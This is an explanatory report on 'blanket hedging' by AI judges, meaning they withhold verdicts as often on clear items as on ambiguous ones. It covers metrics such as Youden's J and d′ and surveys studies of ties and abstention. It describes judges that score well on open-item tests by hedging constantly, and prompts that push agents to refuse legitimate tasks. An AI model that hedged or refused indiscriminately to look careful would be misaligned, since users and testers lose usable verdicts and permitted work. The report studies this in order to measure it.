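# Blanket hedging by AI evaluators as a false display of sensitivity to ambiguity

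## What blanket hedging is and why it can look like good judgement

Blanket hedging occurs when an AI system acting as a judge withholds a verdict about as often on questions that have a definite answer as on questions that do not. The judge is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it may judge another model's answer, a person's argument or a moral case. Some cases have no single right verdict, and "it depends" is a good response to them. But a model can say "it depends" without distinguishing these cases from those with a definite answer, and anyone who looks only at its responses to the ambiguous cases will not notice.

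### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a language model asked for a verdict, score or preference on some item. Developers use evaluators largely because human raters are expensive and demand for ratings keeps growing. They use the verdicts to rank chatbots, filter out toxic text and train other models.

In pointwise scoring, the evaluator sees one response and gives it a number. Under the sample prompt in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the evaluator reasons step by step and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The evaluator may also write a verdict in prose, either alongside one of these formats or instead of it.

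The wording of the prompt limits how an evaluator can handle a doubtful case. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that requires a single integer from 0 to 100 and no explanation. A 50 could therefore mean either that the response was mediocre or that the model had no basis for a verdict. The pairwise prompt in the same paper offers A, B or TIE, and permits a tie only where the two responses are "truly indistinguishable". An evaluator that follows this instruction exactly cannot record that two quite different responses are both defensible.

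### Clear items and open items

An item is clear if the information supplied settles one verdict, whether or not the evaluator can find it, and open if that information leaves more than one verdict defensible. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues trace open items to two faults in the task. The task may be ambiguous, with too little information to pick out one interpretation, or vague, with no indication of where to draw the line. Their example of ambiguity is the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or a group. Two raters can answer differently without either being mistaken. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an endearing name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

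People also disagree about questions that no rewording would settle. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions, including whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, whether parallel universes exist, and whether one patient should undergo a procedure that will leave them paraplegic to save four others from paraplegia. The question about parallel universes presumably has a true answer, but it still counts as open because nobody has the information needed to settle it.

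Guerdan and colleagues think discarding the open items is generally not a workable way to avoid this difficulty, because many people regard judgements of safety and harm as inherently subjective, and testers need to know how models perform on them. Open items also have a separate use, related to agreement among evaluators.

### How a hedge gets past the check

When several evaluators agree, they may all have detected the same quality in what they judged, or they may all share a blind spot. Agreement statistics look alike in both cases, as Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. A shared blind spot is quite plausible, because evaluators can have training data, later-stage training procedures and evaluation templates in common, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They describe a case in which eight of ten evaluators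 prefer response A but three of the eight share one blind spot, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks. Shared errors are also hard to catch, because a method that searches for disagreement finds very little. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) studies them separately, on items where at least 80% of evaluators choose the same answer.

Open items, which have no single right answer, can help testers notice habits that evaluators share. If the information supports two verdicts and five evaluators all return the same one with full confidence, finding the right answer can't explain their agreement. They might still have had a decent reason to lean the same way, so the result falls well short of proof, but it gives a tester grounds to suspect a common habit.

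A sixth evaluator that answers "it depends" would pass, because the check only tests whether the evaluator avoided a confident verdict. A one-line program that prints "it depends" for every input would pass too, without analysing the item at all. Tests with an explicit option for such cases have the same weakness. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) counts "cannot be determined" as correct on questions that nobody can settle, and relies on separate control questions with definite answers to detect a model that always picks that option.

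William's remark comes in two versions. In the open version, the evaluator receives the remark alone. In the clear version, it also receives a sentence explaining that the speaker and William are both devoted Packers fans and that William has just driven six hours through snow to a home game. Two items that differ only in the detail that settles the verdict form a matched pair. Here, the verdict on the clear version is no. But the evaluator might give the same answer to both: "It depends on who is speaking and what they mean. Some people use the word with affection, while others hear an insult."

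For the open version, this answer is about as good as possible, because it covers both readings and names the fact that would decide between them. For the clear version it is a failure, because the item already identifies the speaker and makes their meaning clear enough. But the wording is equally careful in both cases, so a reader who saw only the answer would have to give both copies the same mark. Good human judges do say such things when a case calls for it, which is probably why the phrase earns credit even when it is unwarranted.

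### The forms a hedge takes

A hedge is any response that withholds a single verdict. With William's remark as the item, the usual forms look like this:

- a conditional answer: "It is derogatory if the speaker means the old slur, and harmless if they mean the football fans."
- a tie, where one response calls the remark an insult and the other calls it friendly: "Both responses are equally good."
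- a middle score in place of a verdict: "Derogatory, on a scale from 0 to 10: 5."
- declining to judge: "I can't assess whether this remark is offensive."
- listing every option: "Yes and no are both reasonable."

A tie or a middle score can also be the evaluator's actual judgement. Two responses may be equally good, and a mediocre essay may deserve its 5. A single tie or 5 is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was avoiding a decision.

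Responses with caveats are another borderline case. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines hedging broadly, as the inclusion of opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and grades it from 1 to 5. A response graded 2 has one minor caveat, and one graded 3 has several but still has a clear core position. Only a response graded 5 has so many qualifications that a reader struggles to make out any position. This report defines hedging more narrowly, so "No, though a Dutch listener might wince" does not count as a hedge, because it gives a verdict and only adds a caveat. *It Depends* (2025), a study of ambiguous references, sorts responses into answer attempts, hedges, requests for clarification and refusals. This report counts the last three as hedges because they all leave the tester without a verdict.

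The options offered also limit what a rater can report. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must select exactly one option, with a scheme in which the rater selects every reasonable option, producing a "response set". A rater who must answer yes or no about William cannot report that both answers are reasonable. The rater could do so with a response set containing both, or with a third option, "maybe", provided the instructions tell raters to pick it whenever they find both answers reasonable. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for the condition in which a rater may find several ratings reasonable.

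Letting raters choose several options has an obvious drawback, because a rater who ticks everything will never miss a reasonable answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) guarded against this with human annotators in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. For sentences with two readings, they showed annotators both readings and a distractor, a near-paraphrase that often strayed from the original, so that people would not accept every option. One such sentence was "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can express a worry or break bad news.

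### Three states behind the same words

An evaluator may say "it depends" because the item is ambiguous, because the item has a clear answer that the evaluator does not know, or because the evaluator hedges on every item. The wording may be identical in all three cases.

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty inherent in the task or the data aleatoric. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses because the question is ambiguous, whereas a model that doesn't know the answer spreads its probability over the candidates. Suppose an evaluator must choose between a right and a wrong solution to an integral, but cannot do the integral. The question is unambiguous, so its uncertainty is epistemic. If it calls a tie and says "both solutions have merit", it makes a false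 claim about the solutions when it could have accurately said "I can't tell".

Here, "open" and "clear" describe the item, regardless of what the evaluator knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues instead that ambiguity should depend on what the particular model knows. A question may have several correct answers in the world (the paper calls such a question "world ambiguous") while a given model can produce only some of them, and whether that model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain depends on which ones it can produce. This seems right for somebody who is building an assistant and has to decide what it should do next, but it suits a tester of evaluators less well. If an evaluator's training had covered only the football sense of "Cheesehead", it would face no ambiguity on this view, and its confident "no" on the bare remark would no longer look like a failure.

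To tell ignorance from blanket hedging, a tester has to look at other items. An evaluator that hedges out of ignorance should hedge mostly on items that are hard for it and commit itself where it knows the answer. A blanket hedger also hedges on the easy ones, including the version with the drive through the snow. One response can't show blanket hedging, because a hedge on an open item is consistent with every explanation, and a hedge on a clear item is an error that could have several causes. The term describes an evaluator that, over many items, hedges at about the same rate on clear ones as on open ones. Even this pattern leaves some doubt about the cause, since an evaluator so weak that nearly every item is too hard for it would produce the same rates.

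Blanket hedging doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Psychologists have long known of something similar in people. Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* (1964) defines a response style as a consistency in how somebody responds to the form of a test, apart from the content of its items, and lists "evasiveness, indecision, and indifference" among the main kinds. It describes test-takers who favour the "uncertain" box, others who tick many options when the instructions set no limit, and others who tend to call sentences ambiguous whatever they contain. (Messick's "response sets" are these habits, not sets of reasonable verdicts.) Messick suggests several possible reasons for choosing the middle box: a wish to conceal one's position, indecision over a hard choice, indifference to a dull one, caution, or a different understanding of what the label covers. Only the wish to conceal resembles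 deceit. There is even less reason to assume a motive in a language model, because a prompt that invites ties, or training that favours cautious phrasing, might be enough to produce the pattern.

The opposite failure is false decisiveness, which means giving a single confident verdict on an open item without indicating that another verdict is defensible. An evaluator makes this mistake if it receives William's remark alone and answers "No, this is not derogatory." The 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues would still accept that answer, because it accepts any verdict that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, so both "yes" and "no" would pass. Radharapu and colleagues test whether models stay neutral on questions that divide people, and by that standard either verdict would fail. If the prompt allows only yes or no, the evaluator cannot give a neutral answer, and the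 fault lies with the format. If the evaluator can hedge, a tester has to watch for both blanket hedging and false decisiveness, because pressure against hedging can push an evaluator into deciding cases that it ought to leave open.

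## Why a test made only of open items rewards blanket hedging

A program that always prints "it depends" gets full marks on a test made only of open items, so the tester also needs to include clear items and score them separately.

### Two rates and the difference between them

The correct-hedge rate, H, is the share of open items on which an evaluator hedges. The false-hedge rate, F, is the share of clear items on which it hedges. Discrimination is the correct-hedge rate minus the false-hedge rate:

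J = H − F

A selective evaluator takes a test with 80 open items and 20 clear ones, and hedges on 60 of the open items and 2 of the clear ones. Its correct-hedge rate is 0.75, its false-hedge rate is 0.10 and its discrimination is 0.65. The one-line program hedges on everything, so both its rates are 1 and its discrimination is 0. A program that never hedges also gets 0, and one that hedges on a random third of the items should get close to 0.

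Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use it to choose AI judges. Their argument concerns judges that flag unsafe answers, but the same algebra applies to hedging. If a share x of the items in a collection is open, the evaluator hedges on a share Hx + F(1 − x) of the collection. When the share of open items rises by 20 percentage points, its hedging rate rises by 20 × J points. That is 13 points for the selective evaluator and zero for a blanket hedger, because a blanket hedger's output is the same for any collection.

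J measures only whether an evaluator hedges or commits. The selective evaluator commits on 18 of the 20 clear items, and its J is 0.65 whether all 18 verdicts are right or only 9 are. A tester therefore also has to report accuracy on clear items, counting a hedge as a miss. That accuracy would be 90% if all 18 verdicts were right and 45% if only 9 were.

### The No-Consensus Benchmark

The No-Consensus Benchmark, which Radharapu and colleagues released in May 2025, consists entirely of open items. It has ten datasets in seven categories: moral dilemmas, disputed causation, ambiguous inferences, unsolved scientific questions, matters of taste, public controversies and social customs. Each dataset has between 43 and 100 questions, each with two possible stances. When questions already had human answers, Radharapu and colleagues generally kept only those on which no more than 70% of annotators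 had chosen the same answer.

The study tested five models, all since replaced by stronger ones, in several roles. As an answerer, the model could take a side or call the question debatable. For the judging roles, another copy of the same model wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side. The judge then either compared the two cases, with a tie allowed, or scored each on its own. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or called a tie.

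Neutrality was the percentage of "debatable" answers, ties or identical scores, depending on the role. The table shows each model's lowest and highest neutrality across the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two cases | Scoring each case | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17–92 | 0–26 | 18–86 | 1–27 |
| GPT-4o | 22–97 | 2–39 | 18–43 | 13–69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8–94 | 0–1 | 29–56 | 4–41 |
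| Llama 3.1 8B | 10–96 | 0–3 | 23–34 | 45–75 |
| Mistral 7B | 64–100 | 4–27 | 21–50 | 15–66 |

A judge that always called a tie would score 100%, and no pairwise judge came close. Models that called a question debatable when answering it mostly picked a winner when comparing two cases. Blanket hedging can't have produced this finding, because it would have raised the scores. The benchmark can detect false decisiveness, as intended.

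The weakness matters if somebody uses neutrality as a target, for instance by choosing the judge with the highest score or training a model to raise it. In the answering role, Mistral 7B had the highest neutrality of the five models on seven of the ten datasets, including 100% on the unsolved scientific questions. It may have been good at recognising disputed questions, or it may have tended to pick "debatable" whenever a prompt offered it. Nobody can tell which, because the benchmark has no clear questions.

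A side experiment in the benchmark paper shows how a high score can arise for an irrelevant reason. It replaced the written cases with one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", and used GPT-4o as the judge. On matters of taste, ties in pairwise comparison rose from 22% to 99%. On seven of the nine datasets tested, the judge called a tie more than three-quarters of the time. The paper attributes this to terseness, since the judge disliked both answers and had no basis for choosing between them. By the benchmark's measure, though, these were some of the most neutral judgements in the study. Similarly, the paper reports that when models scored full-length cases individually, they often gave equal marks because both cases were well written.

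GPT-4o's neutrality on questions with conflicting web evidence fell from 85% to 31% when the neutral option was removed. All the main runs included the option so that the models had the best chance of staying neutral.

In discussing what a good score should be, Radharapu and colleagues write that not every disputed question calls for neutrality. They give the example of laws on drinking alcohol, which differ around the world, so a developer in one region may well want its model to take a particular position. They also concede that people may disagree about whether a question belongs in such a benchmark, as with their question about whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. So even a perfectly discerning judge might score below 100%, and a judge that always answers "tie" would beat it.

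### Why adding a few clear items may not help

Suppose the tester adds a small share of clear items and scores the test by plain accuracy, so that a hedge is correct on an open item and a verdict is correct on a clear one. (Assume for now that every verdict given on a clear item is the right one.) On a test with 80 open and 20 clear items, the blanket hedger scores 80%. The selective evaluator hedges on 60 of the open items and gives a verdict on 18 of the clear ones, so it scores 78%, which is lower than the blanket hedger's score even though the blanket hedger ignores the questions.

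| Measure | Always hedges | Selective evaluator | Never hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-hedge rate | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| False-hedge rate | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Plain accuracy | 80% | 78% | 20% |
| F1 on hedges | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| J | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

If both evaluators' behavior stays the same, the share of open items, usually written π, determines which one scores higher. The blanket hedger's plain accuracy is π, and the selective evaluator's is 0.75π + 0.90(1 − π). The two are equal when π is about 0.78. Below that share the selective evaluator scores higher, and on an evenly divided test it leads by 82.5% to 50%.

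F1, a common alternative to plain accuracy, doesn't solve the problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of hedges that fall on open items) and recall (the correct-hedge rate). A blanket hedger has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With 80% open items that is 0.89, against 0.85 for the selective evaluator. Even on an evenly divided test, the blanket hedger would score 0.67. These scores are high because F1 doesn't count the clear items that an evaluator decides correctly.

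An early example comes from *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make models ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. One baseline sampled several answers to each question and treated disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. With Llama 2 7B, on one set of web questions, this method had an F1 score of 69 out of 100 for ambiguous questions, but only 13 for answering unambiguous ones. The paper describes the method as strongly biased towards clarification requests. This bias was visible only because the paper scored the unambiguous questions separately.

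Balanced accuracy is the average of the correct-hedge rate and the share of clear items on which the evaluator commits to an answer. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks evaluators exactly as J does, and any constant strategy scores 0.5. Each rate is computed within its own class, so the mix of open and clear items does not affect the score.

The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges of safety violations, tested on a set where only 8.3% of the answers were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on plain accuracy, by 90% to 85%, and on F1, while A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models 75% of the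 time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, which real judges presumably don't, so I trust the direction of that result more than its size.

### What a false hedge should cost

Plain accuracy charges the same for both mistakes, and a tester can change that. Let a false commitment, meaning a verdict on an open item, cost 1 point, and let a false hedge cost r points. An evaluator's average loss per item is then

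π(1 − H) + r(1 − π)F

The blanket hedger loses r(1 − π). Another evaluator does better than that whenever

r > [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − H)/(1 − F)]

For the selective evaluator on the 80/20 test, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.25/0.90, or about 1.1, so an r slightly above that would be enough. A weaker evaluator needs a larger r. The fraction (1 − H)/(1 − F) is below 1 for any evaluator with positive discrimination, and it approaches 1 as discrimination approaches 0. To guarantee that every such evaluator beats the blanket hedger, r must be at least π/(1 − π), which is 4 here.

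With exactly that penalty, the average loss simplifies to π(1 − J), so ranking by loss is the same as ranking by J. Over the 100 items, the blanket hedger and a program that never hedges each lose 80 points, while the selective evaluator loses 28.

Setting the penalty for false hedges too high creates the opposite problem, because it can reward an evaluator for never hedging. Suppose the penalty of 4 is reused on a test with 50 open and 50 clear items, where the neutral penalty is 1. An evaluator that hedges on 25 of the open items and 10 of the clear ones shows some discrimination (J is 0.30), but it loses 25 points for false commitments and 40 for false hedges, a total of 65. A program that never hedges loses only 50. An evaluator trained on this score could therefore learn to stop hedging, even on open items. In general, an evaluator beats the program that never hedges only if r is below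 [π/(1 − π)] × (H/F), where r is the penalty for a false hedge relative to a false commitment, π is the share of items that are open, and H and F are the evaluator's hedging rates on open and clear items.

The calculation also sets no penalty for wrong verdicts on clear items. An evaluator that can't do an integral would then score better by guessing which solution is right than by hedging, which loses 4 points. The tester can penalize wrong verdicts as well. If each one loses 8 points, a random guess between two solutions loses 4 on average, the same as a hedge, and guessing scores better than hedging whenever the evaluator has more than a 50% chance of being right.

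### DeclineCraft and a score that favours answering

Even a score that corrects for the mix of items can treat the two constant strategies differently. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark of 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The models could look things up in a copy of the wiki from 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki documented only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. These are factual questions, not judging tasks, but admitting ignorance corresponds to hedging, and the arithmetic is the same.

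The paper reports the share of unanswerable questions on which a model admits it lacks the answer (C) and the share of answerable questions it attempts (A). Neither depends on the 700:300 split. The paper also combines the two into a "balanced F1", which treats an attempt as the positive response and gives the two classes equal total weight. Its precision is P = A/(A + 1 − C), and the score is 2PA/(P + A).

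Under this formula, a system that always abstains scores 0 because it attempts nothing. A system that never abstains has A = 1 and C = 0, which gives a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. Both would score 0 on J.

This affects real rankings. With one round of retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its thinking mode off) abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones, for a J of 0.66. GPT-OSS 120B abstained on 60.3% and attempted 98.7%, for a J of 0.59. Balanced F1 puts GPT-OSS slightly ahead, 82.8 to 82.4. The effect is larger for Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, which abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its J of 0.33 shows that it distinguishes the two kinds of question to some extent, but the formula gives it 0.57, which is lower than the score for a system that answers everything.

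Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt from another benchmark, which tells models to answer only from the passage supplied. With this prompt, models declined to answer 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under Thakur and colleagues' own prompt. Much of this increase came from following the instruction, because only 46% of the answerable questions were supplied with the passage they were based on. Still, the new prompt would have looked like a success on a test with only unanswerable questions.

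### Ability and threshold

A prompt can make an evaluator hedge more without making it any better at recognising open items. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that the evaluator hedges when its internal evidence that an item is open passes a threshold. Open items tend to produce more evidence than clear ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

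*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both distributions are normal with the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The selective evaluator has a d′ of 1.96 and a c of 0.30, and the positive c means that it tends to commit itself rather than hedge. Suppose a new prompt includes an instruction to be careful, and the evaluator's false-hedge rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40. If its sensitivity stays the same, its correct-hedge rate will rise from 0.75 to about 0.96. Its score on a test of open items would improve by 21 percentage points, while J would fall from 0.65 to 0.56.

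*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on whether AI agents know when not to carry out a task. The researchers added a strict instruction to Claude Opus 4.7's prompt to check each request and, if anything was wrong, to refuse or ask. Its success on tasks where it should hold back rose from 79% to 93%. But the share of legitimate tasks on which it held back also rose, from 19% to 41%, and d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. The same instruction did raise d′ for two models that had held back too rarely, from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So a prompt can improve a model's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart, but a tester needs both kinds of item to find out whether it has.

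The mix of items can also move the threshold if the evaluator knows about it. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written, and the prompt stated what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the prompt said. An evaluator that learns or guesses that most items on a test are open might similarly hedge more. A hedge rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and a tester should be wary of assuming it holds in another setting.

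d′ is undefined for a complete blanket hedger, because both of its rates are exactly 1 and z is infinite there. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the method to refusals of unsafe requests, uses a log-linear correction for such cases. The usual version adds half a response to each count and one item to each total. On the 80/20 test, this changes the blanket hedger's rates to 80.5/81 and 20.5/21, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 when it should be 0. The error comes from the unequal class sizes and disappears on an evenly divided test. J needs no correction, so it is worth reporting alongside d′.

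### Calibration without resolution

An evaluator can also hedge with numbers, by giving every verdict a probability of 50%. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on every item, whatever the outcome.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier score into three parts:

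Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. Resolution measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the items and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of items in which the event happens.

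Suppose that the right verdict is "yes" on half of a set of clear items. An evaluator that gives "yes" a probability of 50% on every item is perfectly calibrated, because that matches how often "yes" is right. Its resolution is 0, because it gives every item the same probability, and its Brier score is 0.25. Another evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 90% on half of the items and 10% on the rest, and "yes" is right for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is 0.16 and its Brier score is 0.09. If "yes" were right on 70% of the items, the first evaluator's Brier score would still be 0.25, but 0.04 of that would come from poor calibration.

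A tester can't compute a Brier score for the verdict on an open item, because there is no right answer to compare it with, but can ask for the probability that an item is open and score that. On the 80/20 test, an evaluator that always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, with no resolution. The selective evaluator could say 97% when it hedges and 53% when it commits, matching the share of open items in each group, and its Brier score would be about 0.11. Both evaluators would be perfectly calibrated, so a report that gave only calibration would rate them as equally good.

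## How often AI judges hedge: ties, middle scores and declining to judge

Published hedging rates for AI judges range from zero to nearly 100%, but most don't show whether a judge hedges selectively. Showing that requires separate rates for ambiguous and clear items, from the same judge under the same prompt, and few studies report both. Some of the high rates don't measure how often a judge withholds a verdict.

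For a comparison with human raters, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared answers from two language models and could call a tie. The median tie rate across pairs of models was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% where the two models were closely matched, and in general it fell as one model's lead grew (a correlation of −0.575). People therefore hedged more when the models were closer in quality, but even then they usually named a winner.

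### Ties that come from separate scores

Ties can occur even when the judge never compares two answers. In the main benchmark of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100, and the higher score won. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of the pairs tied. The reference scores for the same answers tied in 16.1% of pairs. Even if GPT-5 also tied all of those pairs, it tied about 60% of the pairs in which the references favoured one answer.

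In a second experiment, GPT-5 saw both answers at once and could reply A, B or TIE. On the same 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% with separate scoring to 3.9%. GPT-5 had given tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which the references favoured one answer. When it compared those pairs directly, it chose a side 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. GPT-5 could evidently detect a difference in many of these pairs that its separate scores did not show.

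Direct comparison may have produced too few ties. The published figures imply that about 520 of the 7,000 pairs were equal on both the separate scores and the references, and that GPT-5 called at most about 200 ties outside the 3,662 pairs. It therefore named a winner in more than 60% of the pairs that both measures rated equal. The references are only proxies for quality, though, so a pair rated equal may still have a better answer, and a small gap doesn't establish a clear winner. Comparing every pair also did worse than separate scoring when the judge had to pick the best of four answers on a fixed budget, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

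Separate scoring had a similar effect in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), where a judge scored attempts to convert pictures of tables into structured text. The reference was an automatic measure of each attempt's similarity to the correct table. The judge gave equal scores to 49.1% of pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on another, excluding pairs of identical attempts, which should tie. Among pairs whose reference scores differed by more than 0.05, the rates were still 42.2% and 23.6%. These pairs count as clear items, so the false-hedge rate was high. But the judge was never asked which attempt was better, so the rates reflect the scoring procedure more than any reluctance to decide.

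### Contradictory verdicts counted as ties

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tie rates of 24% to 45% on pairs of passages of unequal quality, even though the judges could not declare a tie. Human assessors had already graded the passages, and each pair combined two of three classes: best available, acceptable and unacceptable. Four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had to choose which passage better answered a search query, then choose again with the order reversed. Yu and colleagues counted a tie when the two choices conflicted.

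Such a tie consists of two definite verdicts that contradict each other. In about three-quarters of the ties, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% both times, which looks more like false decisiveness than hedging, although the tester has no usable verdict either way. Ties were most common where the passages were close in quality, but even when a model compared the best passages with unacceptable ones, nearly a third of the pairs ended in a tie.

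Yu and colleagues also found that the models were right on 85% to 93% of the pairs where they made the same choice in both orders, and concluded that the models are accurate when they express a decisive preference. That conclusion overstates how reliable a single verdict is. On the 2019 queries, Qwen-3-8B got 50.6% of pairs right in both orders and contradicted itself on 45.4%. One of the two choices in each contradiction must be right, so about 73% of its single choices were correct, compared with 93% when the contradictions were excluded.

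One passage in every pair was better than the other, so the study can reveal false ties but not whether the models would contradict themselves more often on passages of equal quality.

### Prompts that raise the tie rate

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had the opposite gap in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. They tested three prompts on 1,000 pairs of summaries, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. Both summaries in each pair were paraphrases by the same language model. Under the simplest prompt, the judge gave a verdict and then explained it. A structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. Under the third prompt, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores and verdict on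 them alone.

The simplest prompt produced no ties at all. The structured prompt produced ties on 71% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model, and Proof-Before-Preference on 82% to 94%. Most of the pairs do seem to have been equal, because two people who each checked a sample of 100 marked 94 and 92 of them as ties. So the high rates were about right for these items, and the zero was the failure. (The simplest prompt, as printed, lists "Tie" as a possible verdict, but elsewhere the paper describes this judge as unable to abstain.)

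It is unclear whether Proof-Before-Preference would also produce ties on unequal pairs. Tapwal and colleagues tested clearly unequal pairs, each with one summary written by a language model and one that an older program had assembled from sentences in the source. Every judge preferred the language model's summary at least 97% of the time, with no ties. But the paper doesn't specify which prompt it used for this test. If it was the simplest one, which never produced a tie even on equal pairs, the result doesn't show how judges would handle unequal pairs under the other two. The paper's main measures don't show this either, because a program that always printed "Tie" would get a perfect score for detecting equality, for neutrality and for ignoring misleading labels.

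Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested equal and unequal pairs of answers under the same series of prompts. They started from a common bias toward answers that display citations. When two answers had the same content but only one had added citations, GPT-5.5 picked the cited one 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts. One remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations, so Zhao and colleagues wrote five prompts of increasing strictness, from a plain request for a preference (level 0) to a prompt that required ties (level 4).

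The study used three kinds of unequal or nearly equal pairs:

- In 100 "soft" pairs, both answers were correct and one was slightly more specific. At least one of two human annotators called a tie on 96.
- In 100 "moderate" pairs, both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91.
- In 150 further pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong.

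At level 0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in every moderate pair. At level 3, where judges were told to put correctness first, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of its decisions on these pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. At level 4, Claude chose the better answer 11% of the time, DeepSeek 15% and GPT-5.5 2%. Nearly all their other decisions were ties.

At level 3, the judges still discriminated well when the soft pairs are treated as the open items and the moderate pairs as the clear ones. They tied 96% to 100% of the soft pairs, and discrimination was about 0.7 for Claude and slightly higher for DeepSeek. Within the moderate pairs, though, their ties matched the human ties poorly. The annotators tied 9 of the 100 pairs. Claude tied 42, apparently counting any pair that it tied in at least one order, but only 5 of those were among the annotators' 9. It also tied 37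 of the other 91, for a discrimination of 0.15. DeepSeek's discrimination was 0.25. Nine pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the judges seem to have distinguished soft pairs from moderate ones better than they identified which moderate pairs were close.

Level 4 comes closest to blanket hedging. GPT-5.5 called about 98% of the moderate pairs ties, so its discrimination between soft and moderate pairs could not have exceeded 0.02, however it judged the soft ones. But when one answer was simply wrong, the three judges still picked the right one at least 93% of the time.

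The judges may also have been following instructions. The moderate pairs have a clear winner only if completeness counts, so a judge told to put correctness first has some reason to call a tie when both answers are correct. Level 4 practically requires a tie in that case, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test and put more weight on the ties at level 3.

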